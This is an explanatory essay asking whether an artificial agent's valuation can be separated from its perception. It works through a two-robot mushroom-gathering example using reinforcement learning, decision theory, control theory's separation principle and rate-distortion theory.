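# Can an artificial agent's values be separated from its perception?

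## What it means to separate valuation from perception

Perception is the process by which an agent works out its situation from raw input. Valuation is any process by which an agent treats things as better, worse or more important. An agent needs both to act, but people who build or study artificial agents disagree over whether they are one process or two. If they are two, an engineer could remove or replace an agent's values without changing how it perceives. Otherwise, changing its values would also change what it perceives, and an agent with no values might perceive very little. The disagreement appears in psychology, the philosophy of mind and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards and penalties. It is hard to settle partly because "separate" can mean several things.

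### Two robots in one wood

Suppose four kinds of mushroom grow in equal numbers in a wood: red edible, red poisonous, brown edible and brown poisonous. Colour is visible from a distance, but it doesn't predict edibility, which shows only in the gills. One robot gathers food there. Another, with the same camera and arm, gathers red pigment for a dye works, where poison does no harm. When both look at the same brown mushroom from the same position, they receive the same image, but the food robot needs only the gills to decide whether to pick it, while the pigment robot needs only the colour.

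Reinforcement learning has standard names for the parts of such a robot. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which the agent chooses an action based on an internal summary of its situation, receives an *observation* from the environment, and updates the summary using the action and the observation. For the robot, the observation is the uninterpreted camera image. The summary is the *state representation*, which treats some situations as different and others as the same. For example, "brown, gills not yet seen" is a single state that covers thousands of different images. The *policy* is the rule that leads from a state to an action (turn the mushroom over, pick it, move on).

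*Reward* is the number that training pushes the agent to accumulate. Suppose the food robot gets +1 for picking an edible mushroom and −1 for a poisonous one, while the pigment robot gets +1 for red and 0 for brown. A *value function* estimates the total future reward to expect from a given state, and it can be high even where the immediate reward is zero. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, explains the difference with coffee. Drinking it is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has value because it leads to drinking the coffee. Similarly, turning a mushroom over brings the food robot no reward, but it lets the robot check the gills. If the robot then picks only edible mushrooms, it can expect 0.5 from each mushroom it comes across (+1 half the time, 0 otherwise), compared with 0 if it picks without checking. The pigment robot gains nothing by turning the mushroom over,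 because its reward depends only on color.

The last part is a *world model*, which predicts what follows from each action, whether good or bad. For example, it predicts that turning a mushroom exposes its gills and that picking it leaves a hole. An agent can do without one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes "model-based" methods from "model-free" ones, which find a policy by trial and error alone. In these terms, perception includes the state representation and the world model, if there is one. Valuation includes reward and the value function, and the policy depends on both perception and valuation. Murphy also mentions a common simplification, in which the observation reveals the true state of the environment. Under that assumption the question of separation does not arise, because the agent has no perceiving to do.

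### Describe first, or do both at once

A reward function takes states as input, but the states can be defined without a reward function. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) take this asymmetry to reflect a basic assumption of the field, that description comes before evaluation and does not depend on it. They connect the assumption with David Hume's warning against inferring "ought" from "is", and with theories of rational choice that take the options as given and then rank them. The assumption has much in its favor. Changing a robot's job, for example, does not change the mushrooms it encounters. An agent that keeps its facts separate from its goals can reuse those facts when its goals change, and someone who does not share the goals can still check the facts.

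On the rival view, an agent describes and evaluates its surroundings in a single act. The psychologist Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, held that animals perceive what their surroundings offer them, "either for good or ill". On his account, to see a flat, rigid, knee-high surface is to see somewhere to sit. Gibson argued that perceivers perceive "a value-rich ecological object" from the start, rather than a value-free object to which they later add meaning.

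*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) comes closer to giving a mechanism, arguing that some representations describe the world and direct action at once. A grocery list can serve as an inventory, in which case a mismatch with the bag means the list is wrong, or as a shopping list, in which case it means the bag has the wrong contents. A hen's food call does both jobs. It tells the chicks that there is food and brings them running, without their first forming a belief, looking up a desire and drawing a conclusion. Millikan takes such signals to be more primitive than pure description or pure instruction, since an animal can use either of those only by combining it with the other. Directing an action is not quite the same as valuing its result, but the argument extends to values easily enough. An engineer could build a food robot with a single signal that fires in response to edible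 gills and drives the arm. That robot would have no purely descriptive representation of gills that the engineer could transfer to the pigment robot.

Researchers disagree about how far the one-act picture extends. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that Millikan's claim, combined with the core of the theory of meaning behind it, makes every representation two-way. If so, Millikan can no longer distinguish primitive signals from the purer kinds of representation that came later. Amir and colleagues deliberately go further than Millikan. They hold that a goal determines which experiences count as the same state, so a state representation already contains values. Haas takes a middle position, that the mind describes things and also constantly rates them as better or worse. Haas does not make evaluation prior to perception, because if any behaviour can be redescribed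 as the pursuit of reward, no finding could count against the claim.

### Four tests

Much of this quarrel is about different things under one name. Four tests pull them apart.

| Test | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Swap test | Valuation is a distinct part, and an engineer can replace it while the perceptual part goes on working |
| Change test | Perception stays the same when the agent's values change |
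| Learning test | An agent can learn to perceive without any reward signal |
| Description test | One can fully describe what the agent perceives without evaluative words |

In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) tried to build a system that passes the swap test. In the usual design, a reward predictor and a world model learn together, and the predictor stays tied to the training task when the task changes. Their system instead estimates a few named properties from the image, such as the agent's coordinates, and calculates reward from them with an explicit formula. A new task needs only a new formula. They trained agents to reach one spot in a set of four rooms, or to push boxes onto given squares, and then moved the targets. Agents that had seen the true properties during training succeeded in 75.6% of attempts by planning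 alone, with no further learning, compared with 79.3% for the same planner with a perfect simulator. A mushroom robot of this design would have colour and edibility as its named properties, and changing its job would mean changing one line. But the formula can use only the properties on the list, so if the list contained only colour, no formula could produce a food robot.

If the food robot's summary has room for only one distinction, training on food makes it keep the one between edible and poisonous mushrooms. Its reward can then be replaced with +1 for poisonous and −1 for edible, to clear a campsite, and it will do the new job at once. It therefore passes the swap test for rewards that depend only on edibility. It fails the change test because it has to relearn under the pigment reward, and afterwards it tells red from brown and no longer registers the gills. When capacity is limited,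 what is worth perceiving depends on the consequences of errors. The robot also has trouble with the learning test. Both distinctions split the mushrooms into equal halves, so only the reward, not their frequencies, gives a learner a reason to keep edibility over colour.

Some methods learn a set of features φ(s) for each state s from reward-free records of which states followed which. They then write any later reward as a weighted sum of those features, R(s) = φ(s)ᵀz, where z is a short list of weights. Suppose the features of a picked mushroom are its edibility (+1 or −1) and its redness (1 or 0). The food robot, which values only edibility, has z = (1, 0), and the pigment robot, which values only redness, has z = (0, 1), so the robots differ only in these two numbers. Linear regression can find z from a few examples of the new reward. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes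 experiments by Touati and colleagues in which a related method, trained on reward-free data, reached about 80% of the performance of agents trained to convergence on each task. This is a good result on the learning test, though it leaves about a fifth of the performance unaccounted for.

It is possible to pass either the description test or the change test while failing the other. The one-distinction robot fails the change test, but "red" and "brown" are neutral words for what it perceives. Gibson's account passes the change test but fails the description test. A postbox offers letter-posting whether or not one has a letter to post, and needs affect only whether one notices. What one perceives therefore stays constant, but it is still something for good or ill. It is less clear whether "edible" passes the description test. Gibson treats nourishment and poisoning as biological facts, separate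 from the pleasure of eating, and a chemist could probably restate "edible" as a limit on toxins. Words like "selfish" are harder to restate neutrally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that calling an act selfish both evaluates it and describes it as giving oneself a certain priority over others. Philosophers dispute whether the evaluation is part of the concept, and the same dispute would apply to what an agent perceives if it learned to detect selfishness.

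### What values might alter, and when

If an agent's perception changes with its values, the change might be in what it attends to, so that the pigment robot never points its camera under the cap. It might be in how finely the agent resolves what it attends to, so that the pigment robot tells forty shades of red apart where the food robot registers one. Or it might be in how the agent groups things, so that the food robot puts a red edible mushroom with a brown edible one, while the pigment robot puts it with a red poisonous one. Amir and colleagues give an everyday example: someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to represent which vehicles are free.

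Selective attention, coarse resolution and unusual grouping all limit which truths a robot registers. A change in what the robot believes is more serious. A food robot that concluded a mushroom was edible because an edible one would bring more reward would be registering a falsehood. A robot that leaves a doubtful mushroom alone because of the penalty for a mistake, however, has not changed its estimate of the mushroom. Valence is the positive or negative character of a state, whether or not anyone feels it. The −1 for a poisonous mushroom gives the robot's state a kind of negative valence, but doesn't imply that the robot feels discomfort.

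Bergqvist and Cowan, in *Evaluative Perception*, reserve the term "cognitive penetration" for cases in which beliefs, desires or moods change an experience while the stimulus, the sense organs, the surroundings and the focus of attention all stay fixed. The pigment robot's ignorance of gills would not qualify, because it comes from where the camera points. Bergqvist and Cowan also distinguish an experience that itself presents something as good or bad from an evaluative judgement about a neutral experience. Noticing that a ring is missing from someone's finger may be a third case, in which a person notices because they care but sees only a bare finger.

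It also matters when values affect perception. Bergqvist and Cowan contrast penetration with perceptual learning, in which long exposure, say to paintings, reshapes the perceptual system itself. A pigment robot that has worked for a year without turning a mushroom over has thousands of views of caps and none of gills. Even with its reward switched off, it will be poor at telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones by their gills. Its old values now affect its perception only through its past experience. By contrast, a robot that takes the day's job as an extra input processes the same image differently on pigment days.

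*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of an agent's past experience on its world model. Simulated agents explored without a task, each under one of 24 built-in drives, such as a bonus for events that the agent's own model had predicted badly. The drives could not adjust the world model directly, so they shaped it only through the experience the agent collected. The researchers then used the finished model to train a controller for an actual task. On 25 movement tasks, many drives did as well as training on the task itself. In Craftax, a game of survival and crafting, the best drive reached 51% of the performance achieved by training on the task. For movement, at least, task rewards therefore pass the learning test. The result is less clear for reward in general, because a curiosity bonus is also a reward. The drive an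 agent followed while learning also affected which tasks its model was later useful for, since many drives that beat random exploration on the movement tasks gave no benefit in Craftax.

In a further stage, Keller and colleagues fitted new task components to the fixed model, then used the new reward to adjust the model as well. While the model stays fixed, the arrangement is the one the swap test requires. Once the model is adjusted, it changes with the task and no longer passes the change test.

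### Why the answer matters

Separation appeals to engineers because it would let them reuse one model of the world for many tasks. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, trained a world model on robot behaviour not tied to any particular task and took rewards from a separate, ready-made model that interprets images and text. Robot controllers practised new tasks inside the world model's predictions and improved both in simulation and on real robots. Where separation fails, replacing the reward does not fully remove the old priorities. They persist in the distinctions the agent never learned to make, and inspecting the reward will not reveal them. Whether separation is possible also determines whether anyone can build a system that predicts the world without preferring any outcome.

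Whether valuation can be separated from perception also bears on welfare, meaning whether things can go well or badly for a system. If valuation can be removed while leaving perception intact, there could be a capable perceiver for which nothing goes well or badly. But if perceiving already involves rating things as better or worse, every perceiver has at least a rudimentary stake in what happens. Haas cites the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that classical computers "don't give a damn", and thinks it basically right that minds do, in the sense that they assess how things are going relative to their goals. But valuation as Haas defines it is a causal mechanism that operates below the level of the person. The food robot arguably already has such a mechanism, and that alone does not make a poisonous harvest bad for the robot.

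## When the best estimate of the world does not depend on the goal

An agent that knows how likely each outcome of an action is, and how good each would be, can multiply the two numbers for each outcome, add up the results, and pick the action with the highest total. Probability and value are separate inputs to this calculation, so changing one need not change the other. Decision theory (the study of rational choice) and control theory (the engineering of systems steered by noisy measurements) both build on this idea and describe an ideal reasoner with unlimited memory and computation. Together they provide the strongest argument that an agent can pass the swap test and the change test.

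### Probability and utility

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) divides a decision into states, outcomes and acts. A state, in Savage's sense, is a way the world might be that the agent cannot control, such as "this mushroom is edible". An outcome is something good or bad that happens as a result, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, this division separates belief from desire, because the agent has beliefs about states and desires about outcomes. The expected utility of an act f is

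U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where P(s) is the probability of state s and u is the utility of the outcome that f produces there. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, only one probability function fits them, and only one utility function apart from the choice of zero and unit. Someone who knew all of the agent's preferences could therefore work out what it believes as distinct from what it wants. For example, an agent that would rather stake a prize on "edible" than stake the same prize on "poisonous" must think "edible" more likely.

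The theorem's axioms already assume much of the separation, so it does not show that real agents have it. One axiom requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on. A robot would violate it by coming to believe a mushroom was edible because the reward for edible ones had gone up. Another axiom requires an outcome to be equally desirable in every state, which is plausible only if the description of the outcome includes everything that matters to the agent. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so "I drink lemonade" has to become "I drink lemonade in hot weather". The modeller therefore needs to know what the agent cares about before listing the outcomes, which means the list depends on the agent's values even though the probabilities don't.

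Savage also defined belief in terms of preference. On his definition, thinking one event more likely than another means preferring to stake a prize on it. This works better as a way of measuring beliefs than as an account of what they are. If the definition were right, an agent that was indifferent between all outcomes could not think rain more likely than snow, and one of Savage's axioms rules such agents out. Nothing could have beliefs without having values, so the two could not be separated. But a weather model that puts the chance of rain at 70% has nothing to stake, and its forecast can still be accurate or inaccurate. The philosopher James Joyce has used accuracy to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, without appealing to bets.

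### The same choices, two sets of beliefs

Richard Jeffrey's theory drops Savage's division. Propositions are the objects of both belief and desire, and an act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts this as an advantage for describing agents that are part of the world they reason about, since Savage's agent cannot assign probabilities to its own acts. For Jeffrey, the desirability of a proposition p is an average over the ways in which p could be true:

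Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p).

The pᵢ can be any set of mutually exclusive possibilities that together make up p, and the answer is the same whichever set one uses, a property called *partition invariance*. Suppose a second wood has equal numbers of brown and red mushrooms, and 80% of the brown ones but only 40% of the red ones are edible. If we divide the possibilities by edibility, picking a mushroom at random is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the food robot, with its usual rewards of +1 and −1. If we divide them by colour, a brown mushroom is worth 0.6 and a red one −0.2, which also average to 0.2. So an ideal agent's choice of categories cannot change which act it prefers, provided it has the right average for each category. Partition invariance applies only to the value of a fixed act. A robot that sees the colour before deciding has a new act available, picking only the brown mushrooms,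 which is worth 0.3 per mushroom encountered.

In Jeffrey's theory, unlike Savage's, preferences need not determine a unique split between probability and utility. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, set out the mathematics behind Jeffrey's theory. Unless desirabilities are unbounded, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. Suppose, for example, that the food robot is back in the first wood, where half the mushrooms are edible, and has not decided whether to pick the one in front of it.

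| Proposition | Probability, first version | Value, first version | Probability, second version | Value, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks it, and it is edible | 0.25 | +1 | 0.375 | +0.67 |
| Picks it, and it is poisonous | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Leaves it | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The second version comes from multiplying each probability by 1 + 0.5V, where V is the value in the first version, and dividing V by the same factor. This preserves probability times value in every row and the ranking of all propositions, including combinations of rows. *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* connects this freedom with the "fractional linear transformations" that Jeffrey discussed, of which V/(1 + 0.5V) is an example. In the first version, the robot considers a mushroom it picks equally likely to be edible or poisonous. In the second, it considers the mushroom three times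 as likely to be edible as poisonous, but poison is also three times as bad as food is good. Picking has a value of 0 in both versions, the same as leaving.

Demski's *Probability is Real and Value is Complex* illustrates the same oddity with a traveller at a fork in the road. After a change of this kind, going left becomes evidence about which of two worlds the traveller is in, but the decision stays the same. Some readers thought this was a mathematical trick. One pointed out that regarding the world as independent of the choice of path already restricts the probabilities the traveller can have. Joyce similarly argues that nobody should expect preferences alone to fix beliefs, and that extra conditions on comparative belief restore a unique answer. Demski replies that axioms such as Savage's, which make the change impossible, are "cheating to rule it out".

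The result limits what an observer can infer from an agent's choices more than it limits what an engineer can build. An engineer who has stored the probabilities in one place and the values in another knows which are which. An observer could see the difference by using the swap test. Suppose an engineer reverses the two rewards and leaves the robot's probabilities unchanged. In the first version, picking is still worth 0. In the second, it is worth 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so the robot leaves the mushroom. Two agents that behave identically under one set of values can therefore behave differently under another.

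### The separation principle

Control theory has a standard problem in which both parts are explicit and can provably be built independently. A hidden quantity x changes over time according to a linear rule, and the controller can add a push u to it. The sensor readings contain Gaussian noise, which is random error that follows a bell curve. The controller minimises a penalty (reward with the sign reversed) that grows with the square of x's deviation from its target and the square of the push. The *separation principle* states that the best controller consists of an estimator and a feedback rule. The estimator is the Kalman filter, a formula that revises the estimate of x after each new reading. The feedback rule multiplies the estimate by a number, the gain, exactly as it would multiply the true x if the controller knew it. Engineers call this property *certainty equivalence*.

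According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), the feedback gain depends only on how the system moves and on the cost function. The filter depends on how the system moves, how the sensor works, how much noise there is and how uncertain the starting point was, but not on the cost function.

A single step is enough to see this. Suppose a robot has drifted an unknown distance x from a line on the floor. Before measuring, it assigns x a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Its sensor has a noise variance of 1 and gives a reading of 1. The best estimate weights the reading by 4/(4 + 1), which gives 0.8, and the remaining variance is (4 × 1)/(4 + 1), also 0.8. The robot then chooses a correction u to minimise the expected value of

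q(x + u)² + u²,

where q sets how much being on the line matters compared with the effort of moving. The best correction is u = −0.8q/(1 + q), which is −0.4 for q = 1 and −0.72 for q = 9. The second robot cares nine times as much about the line and moves almost twice as far. Both estimate x as 0.8 with a variance of 0.8, because q plays no part in that calculation. An engineer can change q and leave the estimator alone, so the design passes the swap test, and the estimate passes the change test.

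The proof rewrites the cost so that uncertainty and action fall into different terms. For q = 1, the cost (x + u)² + u² equals 2(u + x/2)² + x²/2, and the last term does not depend on u. Now write x as 0.8 plus an error that averages zero. The expected value of the first term becomes 2(u + 0.4)² + 0.4. The robot can make the squared part zero by choosing u = −0.4. The extra 0.4 comes from the uncertainty in x, and no choice of u changes it. Lee's proof does the same for a task that goes on over time. It also uses the fact that today's push does not affect tomorrow's uncertainty. Because the controller's push is known, it adds the same amount to the predicted x as to the real x, and the two cancel in the error.

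This fact needs proof, though early writers often assumed it without one, as Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) report in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*. A controller may respond to its readings in a nonlinear way, in which case the readings are no longer Gaussian, and a proof must rule out that such a controller extracts more information from them than a linear one could. This problem arises in continuous time but not when time moves in discrete steps. Georgiou and Lindquist solve it by admitting only controllers for which the feedback loop has exactly one solution for every possible run of the noise. Their proof also covers noise with sudden jumps, provided that the true conditional average of x replaces the Kalman estimate. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) likewise attributes the principle to the linear system and the quadratic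 cost, and finds that the Gaussian assumption plays no role.

A weaker kind of separation holds far more widely, if the estimator passes on the full posterior (the probability of each possible x given the observations) instead of one number. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (Kreidl, 2025) describes it for systems that need not be linear and costs that need not be quadratic. One component computes the posterior from the observations, and another chooses an action from the posterior. The first computation depends neither on the cost nor on the rule for choosing actions. The main requirement is a single controller that receives all the observations and remembers them. Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample does not meet this requirement, because its two successive decisions rest on different information. The best rule there is no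 longer linear, even with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost.

### Where the principle fails

When engineers say that separation fails, they may mean that the controller needs more than a single best guess, that its actions affect what it will later know, or that the estimate itself depends on the goal. Only the last would cast doubt on whether an ideal reasoner's perception is independent of its values.

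A single guess can be inadequate when the cost function is not quadratic. Suppose the floor drops away on the right of the line, so that the penalty for each unit too far right is nine times the penalty for a unit too far left, and moving carries no penalty. The robot should then aim to have only a 10% chance of ending up on the right. With the same posterior as before, that means a correction of about −1.95. A correction of −0.8 would centre the robot on the line, and the extra distance is a safety margin. If the variance were 0.2 instead of 0.8, a correction of −1.37 would be enough. The action now depends on how uncertain the robot is, but its estimate of x is still 0.8. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) reaches a similar result for a controller that must keep its risk within a limit. The feedback rule then depends on the noise, so certainty equivalence fails, but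 engineers can still design the best estimator separately.

Values and perception are harder to separate when an action changes what the agent can observe. Control theorists call this the *dual effect*, because one action both moves the system and changes future uncertainty about it. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) cites a proof that, for one class of systems controlled over a noisy channel, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if there is no dual effect. When there is a dual effect, the controller has to balance reducing immediate cost against gathering information, according to *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025).

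Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, showed how small a change is needed to produce this. They kept the linear system, the Gaussian noise and the quadratic cost, but let the strength of the sensor's signal depend on the push:

y = (C₀ + C₁u)x + noise.

A position sensor whose signal gets clearer the harder a robot presses would behave like this. In their two-step, one-dimensional example, the standard controller starts with a push of about −0.05. If C₀ exactly cancels C₁u at that push, the sensor returns only noise, and the variance of the next state is 1.63. Pushes of about +0.14 and −0.25 are equally good, and either one lowers the variance to 0.28. They raise the cost slightly at the first step, but the better information reduces it by more at the second. The standard push is a local maximum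 of the total cost, so a small change in either direction would lower the cost.

The problem can get worse over many steps. If C₀ and the controller's initial estimate are both zero, the controller doesn't push and therefore gets no signal. Its estimate then stays at zero, so it never pushes. Sattar and colleagues suggest that randomising the initial estimate may prevent this. They also give a condition under which uncertainty stays bounded whatever the controller does. Roughly, the part of the signal that no push can cancel must be enough by itself to track the system.

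Even in this example, Sattar and colleagues prove that the Kalman filter gives the exact posterior for whatever readings come in. Two robots with different costs would reach the same posterior if they made the same pushes and got the same readings. But different costs generally lead them to push differently and so get different readings. Because changing the cost generally changes the observations but not the rule that turns them into a posterior, only the rule passes the change test.

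### When past costs seem to change the estimate

Risk-sensitive control comes closer to making the estimate depend on the agent's values. An ordinary controller minimises the average total cost. A risk-sensitive one might minimise the average of exp(0.25 × total cost), so that one disastrous run counts for more than several poor ones. Lleo and Runggaldier (2023) note in *On the Separation of Estimation and Control in Risk-Sensitive Investment Problems* that estimating first and then acting on the estimate generally does not give the best solution to such problems.

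Return to the robot beside the line, with its posterior mean and variance of 0.8. Suppose it has already incurred a cost of qx² for being off the line, but has no direct reading of how large that cost was. It still has to choose a correction, which will cost (x + u)² + u². An ordinary controller can ignore the past cost, which adds the same amount whatever the robot does next. The exponential, however, turns the sum into a product:

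exp(0.25qx²) × exp(0.25 × future cost).

The past cost has become a weight on each possible value of x. Multiplying the posterior by this weight gives another bell curve, with mean 1/(1.25 − 0.5q).

| Weight on past cost, q | Mean of the posterior | Mean after weighting by past cost | Best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.33 | −1.00 |

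The robot corrects more strongly when q is larger, even though it cannot change the past cost. If it is far from the line, it has already accumulated a large cost, and the exponential makes any further cost most harmful in that case. A risk-neutral robot with the same future cost would choose −0.4 in all three cases.

The mathematician Peter Whittle turned this into a general method, which *iRiSC* (2021) applies to nonlinear systems. Whittle's "past stress" combines the costs already incurred with the evidence about where the system has been, and his "future stress" covers the costs to come. The controller acts on the state that optimises the two together. For q = 1 in the example, that state is 2.0, and the best correction is half of it, the same rule a robot that knew x would apply to x. Certainty equivalence holds again, but the state used as the estimate now depends on what the robot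 is trying to avoid.

The dependence comes from how the calculation is organised, although it looks like a failure of the change test. Kreidl points out that enlarging the state generally turns a total cost that is not a simple sum into one that is. Here the enlarged state would be x together with the cost so far. The robot computes a posterior over both and applies the exponential only when it compares corrections. It gets the same −1.00 for q = 1, and its estimate of x stays at 0.8 throughout. The 1.33 comes from a shortcut that merges estimating with choosing, so it should not be read as a belief about where the robot is. Lleo and Runggaldier prove a related result for investors who cannot observe the factors that drive the market. Replacing those factors with their posterior gives a strictly equivalent problem, provided that a finite list of numbers can describe the posterior. Their case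 is favourable because the investor's trades do not affect the observations.

The variable added in this reply is a running total of cost, so a robot with a different goal would need to keep a different total. A posterior over the system's whole history would serve every goal, because one can calculate any running total from it. But it takes more memory with every step, so an agent with limited capacity, unlike an ideal reasoner, has to decide what to keep. The enlarged state also makes the description test slightly harder to pass, because "cost so far" is an evaluative phrase, although in this example one can describe the same thing neutrally as "q times the square of the distance".

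### Which observations to gather

For an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation, the posterior depends on the prior probabilities, the model of how the world produces observations, and the observations themselves, but not on the goal. These results take the prior and the model as given, so they leave the learning test open. They also don't settle whether the estimates of a predictor that has only been trained to approximate a posterior will be independent of its goals.

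Goals do affect which observations are worth having. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility, and updates its probabilities in the standard way, will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision. If evidence has a cost, the agent should gather it only when the expected improvement in its decision is greater than that cost. In the line-following example, a robot without a reading can do no better than stay put, at an expected cost of 4q. Taking the reading before choosing a correction reduces the expected cost by 3.2q²/(1 + q), which is 1.6 for q = 1 and about 25.9 for q = 9. If taking the reading adds 5 to the cost, the robot with q = 1 should skip it and the robot with q = 9 should take it. The first robot then has an estimate of 0 with a variance of 4, while the second has an estimate with a variance of 0.8, although both started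 with the same prior and reason perfectly.

The same happens to the two robots in the wood, even if both are ideal reasoners. By evening the food robot, which checks the gills, knows which of the mushrooms it passed were edible, while the pigment robot still puts the chance at 50% for each. Each robot has the posterior its own observations support, and their estimates would agree if they pooled those observations.

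## How limited capacity makes perception depend on what errors cost

A real agent, unlike an ideal reasoner, has a finite number of neurons or memory cells, so it must discard most of an image before using it. Which details it can safely discard depends on how it will use the rest, so two limited agents with different goals may have different internal states when they look at the same thing.

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1959, describes the best way to discard information. An encoder turns each situation x into an internal signal z. The *rate* is the average number of bits that the signal carries about the situation, written I(X;Z), and the *distortion* d(x,z) is the cost of using z in place of x. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the lowest average cost that any code can achieve with R bits:

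D(R) = min E[d(X,Z)], subject to I(X;Z) ≤ R.

The theory leaves the choice of d open, and an agent's values can enter its perception through that choice. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that the choice strongly affects the result. Someone compressing photographs might use the squared error in brightness. For an artificial agent, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load* uses the performance lost compared with the best decision. In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2017) give the example of an animal that must not mistake a tiger for a bush but can safely use one representation for tigers and lions.

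### One bit for two robots

Suppose the food robot's mushrooms now go straight into someone's dinner. Accepting an edible mushroom scores 1, accepting a poisonous one scores −9, and declining scores 0. The four kinds are still equally common, and the camera captures both cap and gills, but only one bit reaches the part of the robot that decides.

If that bit carries edibility, the robot picks the edible half and earns an average of 0.5 per mushroom. If it carries colour, half the mushrooms of each colour are poisonous, so picking would earn an average of (1 − 9)/2 = −4, and the robot does best to decline them all and earn 0. The pigment robot, which now gains 1 from a red mushroom and loses 1 from a brown one, earns more when the bit carries colour than when it carries edibility.

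| What the signal carries | Bits | Food robot earns | Pigment robot earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edibility | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A two-bit code works for both robots, so a perceptual system that is neutral between the two jobs needs one more bit than a system built for just one of them. If mushrooms varied in ten independent properties, each with two possible values, a neutral code would need ten bits, while a robot whose job depended on one property would still need only one bit.

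When a code carries less than one bit, costs also determine which mistakes it should make. A code that labels 80% of edible mushrooms and 80% of poisonous ones correctly carries about 0.28 bits. It is useless to the food robot, because a fifth of the mushrooms it labels edible are poisonous, and picking them would lose 1 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9). Another code carries the same amount of information but never labels a poisonous mushroom edible, and recognises only 46% of the edible ones. It mislabels 27% of all mushrooms, compared with 20% for the first code, but earns the robot about 0.23 per mushroom. If picking a poisonous mushroom lost only 1, the first code would be better, earning 0.3 per mushroom.

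Neither code requires the robot to believe anything false. A robot that knows how the second code works will correctly take the label "poisonous" to mean a 65% chance of poison.

Selective perception can save more capacity as the world becomes more complex. Marzen and DeDeo simulated environments with more and more equally likely states, and assigned a random cost to each confusion of one state with another. If an organism had to keep its average cost below that of the least costly confusion, the information rate it needed grew with the logarithm of the number of states. If it could tolerate a higher cost, the rate levelled off, because a larger environment also contains more states that can be confused at low cost, so the organism needs no more distinctions than before. Costs in nature are not random in this way, but the result gives some idea of how much capacity it would take to perceive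 everything equally well.

An agent can also choose how much information to process, instead of having a fixed capacity. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* credits the economist Christopher Sims with first treating an agent's policy as a limited channel from sensory input to action, under the name *rational inattention*. In this approach, each bit the agent processes reduces its reward. If the reduction is 0.6 per bit, the food robot loses more by using the full edibility code than the 0.5 it earns, while the 0.28-bit code leaves a net gain of about 0.06. Good's theorem covers only evidence that is free to use, and a limited agent gives up some reward to process even the evidence already in front of its camera.

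### Paying people for accuracy or for value

According to *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, an early form of the *efficient coding* hypothesis held that sensory neurons use their limited range to maximise the information they carry about the outside world. Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, tested this against the alternative that the neurons minimise lost reward.

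Suppose an animal repeatedly chooses between two options that differ in some quantity s, such as visual contrast, and the value s occurs with frequency f(s). The precision J(s) measures how well the animal can tell s from its neighbours, and the smallest difference it can notice is proportional to 1/√J. Both options fall near s with a probability proportional to f². Mix-ups happen when they differ by less than the noticeable amount, so the number of errors near s is proportional to f²/√J. If reward rises steadily with s, each error also loses an amount proportional to 1/√J, which makes the lost reward proportional to f²/J. The animal has to divide a fixed total of √J over all values of s. Schaffner and colleagues write the best division as

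J(s) ∝ k · f(s)^q,

where k is the overall capacity. The exponent q is 2 for an animal that minimises errors and 4/3 for one that minimises lost reward. The smaller exponent moves precision from common stimuli to rare ones, where coarse coding allows larger and therefore costlier mix-ups.

Schaffner and colleagues first illustrated the reward-based rule with old recordings from six cells in the blowfly's retina that respond to contrast. Biologists had considered these cells the first demonstration of efficient coding in a living organism. The rule predicted their responses almost perfectly, and better than the accuracy-based rule did, without any parameters fitted to the cells. But Schaffner and colleagues call the result anecdotal. Nobody knows how contrast relates to a blowfly's survival, so they assumed that more contrast meant more food. They also had data from only one environment, so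 they could not see whether the code would change with the rewards.

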